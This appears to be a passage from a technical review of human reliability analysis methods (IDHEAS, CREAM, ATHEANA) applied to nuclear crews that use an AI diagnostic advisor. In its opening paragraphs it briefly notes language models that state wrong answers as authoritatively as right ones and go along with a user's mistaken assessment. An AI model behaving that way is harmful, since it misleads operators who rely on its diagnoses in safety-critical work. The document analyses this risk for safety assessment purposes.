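The closest attribute is misleading or wrong information. The NRC's examples are mostly faulty sensors and indicators, but an advisor can mislead even when all the equipment works as designed. The attribute also doesn't account for how persuasive the advice is. An analyst would enter it whether the advisor showed 95% or 55% confidence, though crews would presumably follow the 95% advice more often. According to Nuclear AI Wiki's *Automation Bias*, language models make this worse because their wrong answers sound as authoritative as their correct ones, their stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and they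 tend to agree with a user who has accepted a wrong assessment. A simple ranked list would avoid the last problem, which requires a conversation.

**Correct advice rejected.** The advisor correctly ranks B first but the crew chooses A, perhaps because the advisor has raised false alarms before. "Critical data dismissed" describes this failure well, but its cause is harder to classify. Bye points out that users may distrust a system that is always right or trust one that gives wrong answers. The NRC's attributes include unreliable information and poor training on the limits of an information source, but not trust itself. Cheng and colleagues found that research on computerized procedures rarely discusses trust either.

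A crew that ignores correct advice and makes an error it would have made without the advisor has missed a chance to correct that error. The analyst should therefore reduce the credit for recovery rather than add a new failure. For example, suppose the advisor is right 98% of the time, but crews that have already made up their minds heed only half of its correct advice. They would correct 49% of their errors, for a recovery factor of about 2 (1/0.51).

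**The advisor gives no advice on an unfamiliar event.** Its training examples did not include a rupture with failed radiation detectors, so it shows nothing, and the crew concludes that there is no fault. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes the same error in AI-assisted review of safety documents, where reviewers treat silence as evidence that nothing is wrong even when it reflects only the system's detection limits or gaps in its training data.

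"Detection not initiated" describes the error. Among the IDHEAS attributes, cues that are not obvious fits fairly well because the crew must search for signs without a prompt. Scenario familiarity fits less well because it concerns the crew's experience, and a crew may have practised this event many times in the simulator even though the model's data did not include it. IDHEAS has no separate attribute for events that are familiar to the crew but absent from the model's data.

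Cheng and colleagues describe a similar problem with automated vehicles and ships. When the automation detects a situation it cannot handle, it signals the human to take over; otherwise, the human must first notice the problem. The human can fail to take control in either case, but the two cases require different mental work. Studies of both kinds of takeover found more failures when the automation handled more situations and people monitored it for longer.

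Experience may not protect operators against omission errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to these errors than inexperienced ones. None of these findings provides an error rate for a reactor crew, but analysts should not assume that licensed operators will notice what the advisor misses.

**Correct diagnosis, wrong explanation.** While the reactor is still at power, the advisor correctly names B but cites a rising water level as the reason. The level is steady, because the control system normally holds it within a set band at power. An operator who checks the explanation finds it false and may reject a correct diagnosis.

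Alternatively, the crew believes the explanation and isolates B. The task succeeds, so there is no human failure event and no failure mode to assign. But the crew may begin the cooldown with a wrong idea of how the plant is behaving. The IDHEAS method for dependency between human failure events looks for changes in context caused by an earlier failure. Here the earlier action succeeded, so an analyst who looked only for effects of earlier failures would miss the problem. The analyst could still record misleading information as part of the context for the cooldown, but would have to think of it independently.

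Measuring this error would also require a different kind of study, because HuREX counts errors by their consequences and would not record a false belief that has not yet had consequences.

The advisor's top diagnosis may change from B to A after the crew has begun to isolate B. Switching to A is a wrong decision if B was right, while continuing with B is a failure to revise the crew's understanding if B was wrong. The NRC has failure modes for both errors, and the attributes it lists include fast-changing information and readings that are out of date by the time the crew combines them.

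The attributes do not quite capture why the advice changes. The advice can change even when the leak has not, for instance because closing B's valves alters the pressures and flows that the model uses as inputs. A crew that knew this could discount the change, so training on the advisor would matter.

A change of advice also delays the crew, which IDHEAS can account for. Suppose such changes are a normal part of using the system and raise the median crew's time from 30 minutes to 40, with the same relative spread. The probability of running out of time in the earlier one-hour example then rises from 0.015 to 0.10. With a median of three hours available, it would still be only about one in a million. Simulator studies could measure this delay even if no crew failed.

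### Does a human-centred list cover any technology?

Bye's tentative suggestion that AI may bring no new failure modes beyond those of automation rests on an argument that Xing and Chang also make for digital equipment. It has four premises:

1. People carry out every task through a small set of functions, such as detection and understanding.
2. If a person fails at a task, at least one of the functions it needs has failed.
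3. The definitions of these functions do not depend on the technology.
4. A person who uses an AI advisor still performs the task.

It follows that every human failure with an AI advisor is a failure of one of these functions.

The first two premises are nearly true by definition. If a crew noticed the right cues, understood them and chose the right action, anything that went wrong afterwards counts as a failure of execution. The list is therefore complete, but we can learn little from this about any particular technology. The third premise holds for the five functions but is less certain for the detailed failure modes, some of which refer to alarms and procedures.

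The fourth premise is the most vulnerable. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that operators may gradually stop taking part in the decision as they come to rely on a system and understand it less. They would still be formally responsible for the decision, but in practice they would approve whatever the advisor showed. A human-centred analysis could describe this as a failure to verify, but an analyst who assumed that operators still made their own diagnosis would underestimate its probability.

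The conclusion also covers only human failures. Suppose generator B is leaking and an approved procedure tells the crew to isolate whichever generator the advisor ranks first. If the advisor ranks A first and the crew isolates it, the crew has followed the procedure correctly, but B is still leaking. PRA models normally treat equipment reliability separately from HRA, so the wrong advice needs its own branch. Nuclear AI Wiki proposes separate branches for whether the advice is correct and whether the operator follows it.

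These branches also show why a failure mode can cover an error without predicting its rate. Suppose the advisor is right 98% of the time. When it is right, the crew still fails in 0.2% of cases. When it is wrong, the HEP depends on how often the crew follows it and does not recover in time:

| Wrong advice followed without recovery | Overall HEP |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0040 |
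| 30% | 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0080 |
| 60% | 0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.0140 |

The illustrative HEP without an advisor was 0.0086, so the advisor lowers it only if crews follow fewer than about one in three wrong diagnoses. "Failure of understanding" could describe the crew's error in every row, whether the advice was right or wrong, but in the middle row the crew is 150 times as likely to fail when the advice is wrong as when it is right.

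The NRC wants the failure modes in its framework to be complete, separate from one another, observable, and specific enough to distinguish failures with different causes. It considers the five main modes complete but not specific enough.

Analysts can add attributes to the method, and the NRC expects new interface technologies to require some, but each new attribute also needs a weight. With the IDHEAS-ECA placeholder weight of 1.1, adding "overconfident advice" would raise the minimum human error probability for understanding from 0.001 to 0.0011. That increase is far too small if crews follow 30% of wrong diagnoses.

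Skogstad and colleagues make the same point about other HRA methods. An analyst could place AI under the interface, task complexity or training, but their developers did not set the numbers with AI in mind. Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and context factors designed for AI. They also note that AI is much easier to include when investigating a past event, because the analyst already knows how the system behaved and what happened. A description and an explanation of the event may be enough for an investigation, but a PRA also requires its rate.

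### New failure modes or new names?

Nuclear AI Wiki disagrees with Bye, at least on the surface. Nuclear AI Wiki's *IDHEAS-ECA* proposes four new cognitive failure modes, but each has a close match in the NRC's existing list:

| Proposed failure mode | Meaning | Existing match |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Following a wrong recommendation without independent evaluation | Data collection ended too early, or failure to evaluate the decision |
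| Alert fatigue | Ignoring the advisor after many low-value messages | Failure to attend to a source |
| Mode confusion | Misunderstanding the advisor's mode, context or confidence | Incorrect mental model |
| Reconciliation failure | Accepting or dismissing conflicting advice without investigating | Conflicts in data not resolved |

The wiki assigns reconciliation failure to the "teamwork" function, but in IDHEAS that function covers only work between separate teams. A crew member's disagreement with the advisor would come under understanding or decision-making.

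The new names help an analyst know what to look for, but using them as failure modes causes a problem, most clearly with automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. In the NRC framework, this tendency would be a cognitive mechanism, like anchoring, that falls between the context and the error. The NRC advises against defining failure modes by cognitive mechanisms because these mechanisms overlap.

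The wiki classifies automation bias inconsistently. Its page on IDHEAS treats automation bias as a failure mode, while its summary of the HRA report also treats it as a context factor. An analyst who used it as both could count the same effect twice.

Nuclear AI Wiki's *Human Reliability Analysis* proposes three human failure events that need similar care: following incorrect advice, overriding correct advice and failing to detect a hallucination. An operator who believes a hallucinated diagnosis and acts on it has both failed to detect a hallucination and followed incorrect advice, but the PRA model should count this as one failure.

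### Analysis without measurement

Most recent work in this area analyses what could go wrong without measuring how often it does. Nuclear AI Wiki works through scenarios with three HRA methods, but describes all its numbers as illustrative. It finds that AI reliability and automation bias contribute most of the uncertainty. That result depends on the chosen input ranges, so it helps set research priorities but is not evidence of how crews behave.

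Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* recommends using ATHEANA to find dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to analyse the mental failures, and SPAR-H to calculate the human error probability (HEP). The first two steps are in a sensible order, but the last could discard much of what the analyst has learned, because SPAR-H calculates the HEP from different factors. SPAR-H's treatment of dependency also cannot represent how an operator's response depends on both an earlier action and the AI's recommendation.

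Xiao and colleagues link interface problems to IDHEAS-ECA failure modes, but the events they studied did not involve AI advice. *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (Jafarli and Al-Douri, 2026) applies cognitive HRA methods to aviation and raises the possibility of conflict between AI-based systems and operators. Incidents can show how such a conflict develops, but neither they nor the events Xiao and colleagues studied can provide an error rate.

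In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, a language model wrote tube rupture scenarios and analysed them with IDHEAS-ECA, and two experts in the method reviewed the results. Despite its title, the study provides no information about how operators respond to AI advice, because the model did the analyst's job.

The missing probability that a crew follows wrong advice may be easier to measure than an ordinary HEP, because crews probably follow wrong advice more often than they fail at a practised task. If they follow it 30% of the time, about 80 trials would estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points (with 95% confidence). Each crew should probably receive only one wrong diagnosis, since it would be more suspicious afterwards, so the study would need about 80 crews. With 14 crews, as in the international study of HRA methods, the margin would be about 24 points, which is too wide to tell whether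 the advisor in the example helps or harms.

The trial's result would apply only to the advisor the crews had used. Skogstad and colleagues warn that a system that keeps learning can quickly make an analysis out of date. A plant could avoid this by freezing the model after the trial and repeating at least part of the trial before installing an update.

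## Common performance conditions and control modes in CREAM

CREAM, which the psychologist Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, starts with context, whereas IDHEAS starts with the mental functions a task needs and then adjusts for context. Its underlying model is based on the assumptions that context determines how much control people have over a situation, and that they act more reliably when they have more control. Control here describes how a person chooses the next action, from thinking well ahead to acting almost at random.

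In *CREAM*, an online introduction from about 2002, Hollnagel argued that modern technology had shifted work from "doing" to "thinking", so analysts needed a method for tasks such as diagnosis and planning. The basic version of CREAM, meant for screening, gives a range for the HEP, and the extended version gives a single value.

### Nine conditions and four control modes

The analyst first rates nine common performance conditions, which are CREAM's version of PIFs. Bedford and Bayley (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, list the possible ratings and their expected effects on reliability:

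| Condition | Improves reliability | No significant effect | Reduces reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of organization | Very efficient | Efficient | Inefficient, deficient |
| Working conditions (lighting, noise, interruptions) | Advantageous | Compatible | Incompatible |
| Adequacy of man-machine interface and operational support | Supportive | Adequate, tolerable | Inappropriate |
| Availability of procedures and plans | Appropriate | Acceptable | Inappropriate |
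| Number of simultaneous goals | – | Fewer than capacity, matching capacity | More than capacity |
| Available time | Adequate | Temporarily inadequate | Continuously inadequate |
| Time of day | – | Day | Night |
| Adequacy of training and experience | Adequate, high experience | Adequate, limited experience | Inadequate |
| Crew collaboration quality | Very efficient | Efficient, inefficient | Deficient |

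The analyst counts the conditions that improve reliability and those that reduce it, then looks up the two counts on a chart divided into four control modes:

| Control mode | How people choose the next action | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | They look ahead and consider wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | They follow a known procedure, with some improvisation | 0.001 to 0.1 |
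| Opportunistic | They react to whatever stands out, with little planning | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | They choose haphazardly | 0.1 to 1 |

Bedford and Bayley ran all 31,104 possible sets of ratings through the basic version of CREAM. About 52% led to tactical control, 37% to opportunistic, 7% to scrambled and 4% to strategic.

### The tube rupture in the basic version

Suppose a well-trained day shift faces a steam generator tube rupture with plenty of time and good procedures. Working conditions, procedures, available time, training and crew collaboration improve reliability, while organization, number of goals and time of day are neutral. The "advantageous" rating for working conditions follows a default used in *A French Experiment About CREAM* (Fauchille and Roisin, 2016), which describes a trial at the French nuclear safety institute IRSN.

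An AI advisor would normally belong under the interface condition, whose name includes "operational support". This example assumes the interface is "adequate" without the advisor, "supportive" when the advisor is right and "inappropriate" when it misleads the crew. CREAM also adjusts some ratings because the conditions affect one another, but the example omits this step.

| Situation | Conditions that improve | Conditions that reduce | Control mode | Probability of failure |
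|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advisor | 5 | 0 | Strategic | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Advisor is right | 6 | 0 | Strategic | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Advisor is wrong | 5 | 1 | Strategic | 0.000005 to 0.01 |

The basic version gives the same result in all three cases. The interval's upper limit is 2,000 times its lower limit, so an advisor could change the HEP a great deal without moving it outside that range. For a crew near a boundary on the chart, however, one more favourable rating could change the mode from tactical to strategic and lower the upper limit tenfold. The advisor's apparent value would then depend mainly on where the crew started on the chart.

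The count does not depend on the task either. Bedford and Bayley point out that any two tasks with the same ratings get the same interval, so diagnosing the leak and closing a valve would be treated as equally likely to fail.

### Failure types and weights in the extended version

In the extended version, the analyst divides the response into steps, assigns each one an activity from a list of 15, such as "diagnose", "monitor" or "execute", and picks the most likely failure in the cognitive functions that the activity requires. Each type of failure has a nominal probability. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *An Improved CREAM Model Based on DS Evidence Theory and DEMATEL*, reproduce Hollnagel's values:

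| Function | Failure types and nominal probabilities |
|---|---|
| Observation | Wrong object observed (0.001); wrong identification (0.07); observation not made (0.07) |
| Interpretation | Faulty diagnosis (0.2); decision error (0.01); delayed interpretation (0.01) |
| Planning | Priority error (0.01); inadequate plan (0.01) |
| Execution | Action of wrong type (0.003), at wrong time (0.003), on wrong object (0.0005) or out of sequence (0.003); missed action (0.03) |

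The two values of 0.07 in Xu's table may be misprints, so analysts should check both before using them. They exceed their own upper limit of 0.017, and Xu and colleagues use 0.007 for wrong identification in their worked case. Bedford and Bayley's calculations use 0.07. A misprint could change the estimated probability of an observation error tenfold.

Each of the nine conditions has a weight that depends on its rating and on the cognitive function. The probability that a step fails is:

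P(step fails) = nominal probability × w1 × w2 × … × w9

These are the weights for the interface condition:

| Interface and operational support | Observation | Interpretation | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Adequate or tolerable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inappropriate | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The weight for interpretation and planning is 1 at every level, so a diagnostic aid cannot change the calculated probability of a faulty diagnosis through this condition.

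For the day shift in the example, the other eight weights multiply to 0.128 for observation and execution, 0.1 for interpretation and 0.0625 for planning. With one plausible failure from each function, the results are:

| Failure | No advisor | Advisor "supportive" | Advisor "inappropriate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the wrong generator's monitor | 0.000128 | 0.000064 | 0.00064 |
| Diagnosing the wrong generator | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
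| Making an inadequate plan | 0.000625 | 0.000625 | 0.000625 |
| Closing the wrong generator's valve | 0.000064 | 0.000032 | 0.00032 |
| At least one of these | 0.0208 | 0.0207 | 0.0216 |

The last row is calculated assuming that the four failures are independent and that any one of them makes the response fail. Xu and colleagues instead take the highest single probability as the overall HEP, which gives 0.02 in every column. With either method, the difference between the best and worst possible interfaces is at most about 4%.

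The diagnosis value of 0.02 is also the lowest CREAM allows. When all nine conditions are at their best, the interpretation weights multiply to 0.1, and the crew would still misdiagnose one rupture in 50. That rate is 20 times the minimum for understanding in IDHEAS-ECA. The Korean crews made 12 diagnoses without an error, which is too few to show which value is closer to the actual error rate.

The same 0.02 lies above the strategic interval, which ends at 0.01, so the two versions of CREAM give contradictory results for this crew. Bedford and Bayley found that such contradictions are common. All 13 failure probabilities fall within the interval from the basic version for fewer than 1% of the possible sets of ratings, although individual probabilities do so about 70% of the time on average. They conclude that analysts should treat the two versions as separate methods.

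### Other ways to credit the advisor

Bedford and Bayley also found that the conditions affect interpretation less than any other function. The combined weight rises by a factor of 2,400 for interpretation and 93,750 for execution from the best to the worst possible context. They suggest adding conditions that better distinguish easy from hard interpretation. Procedures have a weight of 1 for interpretation too, as does the organization. A computer-based procedure that worked out the diagnosis for the crew would therefore also leave the 0.02 unchanged.

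An analyst could credit the advisor through another condition, available time. If the advisor saved enough time to change the rating from "temporarily inadequate" to "adequate", the probability of a faulty diagnosis would halve. That credit would be for speed, however, and a faster diagnosis could still be wrong.

The choice of failure type matters more. An analyst might judge that a crew with an advisor no longer diagnoses the rupture but only decides whether to accept the advisor's diagnosis. "Decision error" has a nominal probability of 0.01, so the result would fall from 0.02 to 0.001. This twentyfold reduction would come entirely from relabelling the task. Liinasuo and Porthin's view that the computer does most of the diagnosis in a modern control room could support the new label, but it is not evidence for the new probability.

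### An advisor that is usually right

A rating of "supportive" describes an interface that helps. An advisor that is right in 98% of cases and wrong in 2% helps in most ruptures and may do harm in a few. For observation and execution, the analyst can average the two weights:

0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.59

This average is close to the "supportive" weight of 0.5, so using a single rating seems to make little difference at this accuracy, but the average rises quickly as accuracy falls. By these weights, an advisor that is right less than eight times in nine is worse than an "adequate" interface with no advisor. Bedford and Bayley note that Hollnagel offered the numbers as plausible rather than definitive, so the eight-in-nine threshold is only an illustration.

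The average also does not show when the advisor is wrong. If the advisor were right only half the time in ruptures with failed radiation detectors, its average weight in those ruptures would be 2.75, or 5.5 times the "supportive" weight, when the crew's own readings are also at their poorest. Xiao and colleagues criticize CREAM and other second-generation methods for representing changing control-room conditions poorly, and advice whose quality changes from minute to minute is such a condition.

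Separate analyses for right and wrong advice would be better than one rating. Fauchille and Roisin did something similar when a task involved both the control room and a floor operator. They rated the conditions separately for each place, because the control room might be calm while the floor operator worked in smoke.

Separate ratings would still not solve the problem for diagnosis, because the extended version gives 0.02 for both branches. In the earlier hypothetical example, crews failed in 0.2% of cases when the advisor was right and 30% when it was wrong. To represent such a difference in CREAM, an analyst would need new interpretation weights for the interface condition and data to set them.

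The control modes have a similar weakness. A crew that trusts a wrong diagnosis may look ahead, follow the procedure and work together calmly while it isolates the wrong generator. This fits Hollnagel's descriptions of tactical or even strategic control. More control makes success more likely only if the crew has a roughly correct picture of the plant.

### Predictions compared with simulator crews

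*International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011) reports the tube rupture results from a comparison of HRA methods that used simulator trials at Halden. In one of the nine human failure events, a relief valve's indicator misleadingly showed the valve as closed, and every crew failed to complete the required action in the time allowed.

The team using CREAM gave this event its highest HEP, a little over 0.2, by lowering the rating for available time because the false indication would slow the crew down. The comparison found no clear place in CREAM for misleading indications, although the interface condition might partly cover them. The team therefore had to account for the misleading information indirectly, through its effect on time.

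The other eight HEPs lay within 0.04 of one another. One of them was for identifying and isolating the ruptured generator in the more complex scenario. Half the crews failed this task, so CREAM greatly underestimated its difficulty. The team had discussed several possible difficulties in its preliminary analysis but had trouble translating them into CREAM's conditions. The only negative factor in its final analysis was available time in the relief-valve event.

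The team also departed from the standard method by adding the probabilities of all four kinds of failure instead of choosing the dominant one. The reviewers thought strict use of CREAM would have produced even lower HEPs. They judged the method better at prompting analysts to think of possible errors than at showing which were likely.

The reviewers noted that 62 of CREAM's 116 weights equal 1. This is expected for 48 of them, which belong to ratings that are neutral by definition. In the other 14, a rating that should help or harm performance has no effect on a particular function. Seven of those 14 weights are for interpretation.

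*A Simulator Study of CREAM to Predict Cognitive Errors* (2003), an earlier Halden experiment, tested whether CREAM could predict the kind of error rather than its probability. Researchers predicted the most likely error at several points in two difficult fault scenarios, then ran each scenario 15 times with different operators. People with no prior knowledge of the experiment scored the errors from video, eye-tracking and operators' spoken thoughts. Some predictions were right, but the results were less encouraging than those of a previous Halden study. The researchers concluded that the method needed more development before use in safety assessments.

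IRSN had a more positive experience with CREAM, though it tested something different. Fauchille and Roisin report that CREAM gave HEPs of the same order of magnitude as other methods for about ten human failure events. IRSN then used it for about 30 events involving hydrogen leaks. The agreement between methods showed IRSN that CREAM could handle tasks outside the emergency procedures, but it does not show that any of the methods matches what crews do.

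Analysts at IRSN sometimes rated the same event differently. For example, they sometimes disagreed about whether alarm noise made working conditions "compatible" or "incompatible", or whether procedures were "appropriate" or merely "acceptable". IRSN wrote a user's guide with default ratings and recorded the reason for each exception. A plant with an AI advisor would need similar rules for when to rate the advisor "supportive".

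The choice of failure type leaves just as much room. If an operator closes a valve too late, the analyst could call this an action at the wrong time (0.003) or a missed action (0.03). In an invented example, IRSN chose the missed action, with poor working conditions, too many goals and good procedures:

0.03 × 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.096

The other label would have given 0.0096. The tenfold difference is as large as the effect of changing the interface from "supportive" to "inappropriate".

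### Fuzzy and Bayesian variants

Many researchers have tried to make CREAM's ratings less rigid. In fuzzy versions, a condition can belong partly to two levels, such as "adequate" and "supportive". Bayesian versions assign probabilities to the possible levels and control modes. Hollnagel himself contributed to this work as a co-author of *A probabilistic approach for determining the control mode in CREAM* (Kim, Seong and Hollnagel, 2006). Outside nuclear power, *Modifying a method for human reliability assessment based on CREAM-BN* applied a Bayesian network to a petrochemical control room.

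For digital nuclear control rooms, *A Fuzzy CREAM Method for Human Reliability Analysis* (Yao, Yan and Tran, 2022) gives the common performance conditions different levels of importance and links them to the control modes through fuzzy logic. The paper validates the method by showing that its results are consistent with those of traditional CREAM. This is a reasonable check of the new mathematics, but it cannot show that CREAM's original numbers suit digital control rooms.

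Xu and colleagues used evidence theory, in which experts state how confident they are in each rating, and reduced the weights of conditions that overlap. In their example, three experts rated the conditions for a wrong identification. The correction for overlap raised the HEP from 0.0037 to 0.0046, an increase of about a quarter. Xu and colleagues describe the effect as 0.09%, which is the difference in percentage points. They had no crew data to show which value was better.

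The rule for combining expert opinions could be risky when used to assess an AI advisor. In the example, one expert was 50% confident that the procedures were "inappropriate", while another was certain that they were "appropriate" or "acceptable". The combined result gave no weight to "inappropriate". If one expert were certain that an advisor was at least adequate, the rule would likewise discard another expert's doubts about it.

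The variant also keeps the blind spot for diagnosis. Xu and colleagues correct each weight β with this formula, in which w measures how independent the condition is:

corrected weight = w × β + (1 − w) × 1

For interpretation, β is 1 at every level of the interface condition, so the corrected weight is also 1 regardless of the experts' beliefs or the value of w.

Bedford and Bayley's own replacement for the basic version has the opposite problem. It estimates the combined weight from r, the number of improving conditions minus the number of reducing ones. For interpretation, the formula is:

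log10(combined weight) ≈ 0.0041r² − 0.2046r + 0.2244

In the tube rupture example, a "supportive" advisor raises r from 5 to 6, which lowers the estimated weight from 0.20 to 0.14 and the predicted rate of interpretation errors by about 30%. This reduction appears only because the formula treats all nine conditions alike, and it disappears when the exact weights are used.

None of these variants was designed for AI advice, and several appeared after Hollnagel had disowned the method. In a note added to the online introduction in 2012, he called CREAM obsolete because it focuses on how actions fail instead of how performance varies, and because it supports the idea of "error". He also objected that it analyses only the human part of the system. That objection is especially relevant to an AI advisor, because the crew and the software would produce the diagnosis together.

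## Misleading indications and error-forcing contexts

In the Halden trials, no crew that received a false valve indication overcame it, yet CREAM had no clear place to record such an indication. ATHEANA starts from situations like this. The NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007) argues from past accidents that highly trained people with detailed procedures cause serious damage mainly when the plant behaves in ways their training and procedures did not anticipate or when the instruments mislead them, and seldom through a random slip such as skipping a step.

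An unsafe act is something plant staff do wrongly, or fail to do when needed, that makes the plant less safe. Different unsafe acts can lead to the same human failure event. For example, a crew may fail to isolate a ruptured steam generator because it never notices the rupture or because it isolates the wrong generator. An error-forcing context is a combination of plant conditions and PIFs that makes unsafe acts more likely, though "forcing" is too strong a word because the crew may still act correctly.

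### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

Early in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, rising pressure opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, as designed. The valve should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room was on while the solenoid that opened the valve had power. When the power was cut, the light went out, and the operators believed the valve was closed.

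The light showed the command sent to the valve, and nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position. The two normally agree, so operators could rely on the light. Coolant escaped through the valve for more than two hours before someone closed a backup valve on the same line.

Meanwhile, other readings led the crew to believe that the reactor's coolant system was full, so they cut back the emergency water injection. According to the NRC guide, they persisted despite signs that the plant was getting worse. According to an NRC analysis of the accident in ATHEANA's terms, operators also long overlooked the possibility of steam in the coolant, although thermometers in the core indicated damage.

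In ATHEANA, the stuck valve is a plant condition, and the design of the light is a PIF. Cutting back the injection was an error of commission, and leaving the backup valve open was an error of omission. A soft control could create the same context if its valve symbol changed color as soon as the operator sent the command.

### Adding up the contexts

ATHEANA calculates the probability of a human failure event in an accident scenario S as:

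P(failure | S) = Σi Σj P(contexti | S) × P(unsafe actj | contexti, S)

The first term is the probability that the scenario occurs in context i, and the second is the probability of unsafe act j in that context. One of the contexts is the expected version of the scenario, which ATHEANA calls the nominal context. The contexts must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 1.

The NRC guide illustrates the formula with a loss of feedwater, after which the crew must start feed-and-bleed cooling and keep it running:

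| Context | Probability of the context | Crew never starts cooling | Crew stops cooling too early | Contribution to the HEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0091 |
| More difficult | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0110 |
| Total | 1 | | | 0.0201 |

The difficult context occurs in one case in ten but contributes 55% of the HEP.

In another of the guide's examples, the HEP is 0.005 in the expected context. Unrelated alarms distract the crew in half of all cases, and a quarter of the crews are especially slow and methodical. Both conditions hold in 12.5% of cases, where the HEP is 0.3. Those cases alone contribute 0.0375 to the overall HEP, more than seven times the estimate for the expected context. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much an analyst can miss by examining only the standard scenario.

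### Searching for deviations

The formula is useful only if the analyst finds the difficult contexts. Dawson (2007) compares three HRA methods and identifies this search as the feature that makes ATHEANA unique.

The analyst first describes the expected scenario and looks for weak points in the crew's procedures, training and displays. For example, a procedure may check a reading once and never send the crew back to it. The analyst then applies a list of guide words, similar to those that chemical engineers use in hazard studies, to both the initial fault and the events that follow. For a steam generator tube rupture, they might suggest:

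| Guide word | Possible deviation |
|---|---|
| No | The radiation monitors give no alarm |
| Smaller | The leak is so small that the pressurizer level barely falls |
| Late | The generator's level starts to rise after the crew has passed the step that checks it |
| Partial | An isolation valve closes only halfway |
| As well as | A steam line breaks at the same time |
| Repeated | A relief valve opens a second time |

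The guide also lists questions about the instruments. Does the scenario involve failed indicators? Are any indications calculated from other instruments that have failed? Do false indications combine with genuine ones to resemble a situation the crew expects?

Differences between crews can matter too. In one of the guide's examples, an operator must close a valve by hand on the turbine building roof within 30 minutes. Snow, ice or bad weather would slow the work for about a quarter of the year, and about a fifth of the crews tend to send the operator 10 to 15 minutes later than the others. The analyst treats the two conditions as independent, expects both in 5% of cases, and examines the combination as one deviation.

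This search can produce far too many possibilities. The analyst drops those that are very improbable, have little effect or leave the crew an easy way to recover, then merges similar ones.

### How crews responded at Halden

The International HRA Empirical Study tested crews in such contexts. According to the NRC's final report, fourteen licensed crews from two units of one plant used a full-scope simulator of a Westinghouse reactor. Each crew ran a simple and a complex version of two accidents without knowing the scenarios in advance. The staff who analysed the crews' performance had not seen the HRA teams' predictions.

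In the simple tube rupture, the radiation alarms sounded almost immediately. In the complex one, a steam line broke at the same time and the secondary radiation indications failed without the crews' knowledge. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) explains that the procedures did not fit this situation well. Most of the successful crews worked out what had happened, mainly from the rising level in one steam generator, and entered the tube rupture procedure on that basis rather than through its written entry conditions.

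Later in the complex scenario, a relief valve stayed partly open after the crew used it to lower the reactor's pressure. Half the crews saw an indication that it was open, and the other half saw an indication that it was closed. Each crew had five minutes to order the backup valve closed.

The complex loss of feedwater also involved false readings. Crews were supposed to start feed-and-bleed cooling when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. Two of the three level indicators stuck slightly above 12% while the generators emptied, so a crew that trusted the readings would never see the condition met.

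*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* gives these counts:

| Task | Condition | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the ruptured generator | Simple scenario | 1 of 14 |
| Identify and isolate the ruptured generator | Steam line break, no radiation indications | 7 of 14 |
| Order the backup valve closed | Leaking valve shown as open | 0 of 7 |
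| Order the backup valve closed | Leaking valve shown as closed | 7 of 7 |
| Start feed-and-bleed before the generators run dry | Simple scenario | 0 of 10 |
| Start feed-and-bleed before the generators run dry | Two false level readings, weak pump | 7 of 10 |

The NRC's final report differs slightly on the first row and states that all the crews succeeded.

The relief valve comparison is the cleanest because only the indication was meant to differ between the two groups. If seven of the fourteen crews would have failed whatever they saw, the chance that a random split would put all seven in the "closed" group is 1 in 3,432. In the other two comparisons, more than the instruments differed. The steam line break could also explain some of the signs of a rupture, and the weak pump in the feedwater scenario encouraged crews to keep trying to restore the water supply.

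The extra difficulty of the complex rupture mostly affected the task for which the crews lacked information. One crew failed to cool the reactor quickly enough in the simple version, but no crew failed at this in the complex version.

These failure rates are too high to use directly as HEPs in a PRA. The study set stricter success criteria than most PRAs, and crews that missed a deadline often managed the accident anyway. All seven crews that let the steam generators run dry started feed-and-bleed within the next 25 minutes.

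In a smaller American follow-up, by contrast, all four crews started feed-and-bleed in time despite a misleading flow meter. A valve left open diverted the water from an emergency feedwater pump while the meter still showed full flow. The plant computer's safety display relied on the same flow signal, so it gave no warning that cooling had been lost. However, the crews could see the steam generator levels falling, which contradicted the meter.

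Later in the same scenario, a tube broke in a generator just as the crew began to refill it. The incoming feedwater could hide the leak, and there was initially no radiation signal on the secondary side. Three of the four crews failed to isolate that generator in time, whereas none of three crews failed in a standard rupture. With so few crews, the comparison is only suggestive, but a false reading seems less dangerous when other instruments clearly contradict it.

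### The same contexts in IDHEAS

IDHEAS handles these situations through two of its base PIFs: information availability and reliability, which covers missing or misleading readings, and scenario familiarity, which covers how well experience and training have prepared the crew for the event.

IDHEAS calculates the HEP for a context that the analyst has already defined. To reproduce ATHEANA's sum, the analyst would have to calculate one HEP for a rupture with working radiation monitors and another for a rupture without them, then add the two, weighting each by how often its context occurs. Entering "unreliable information" once for all ruptures would not distinguish the two cases.

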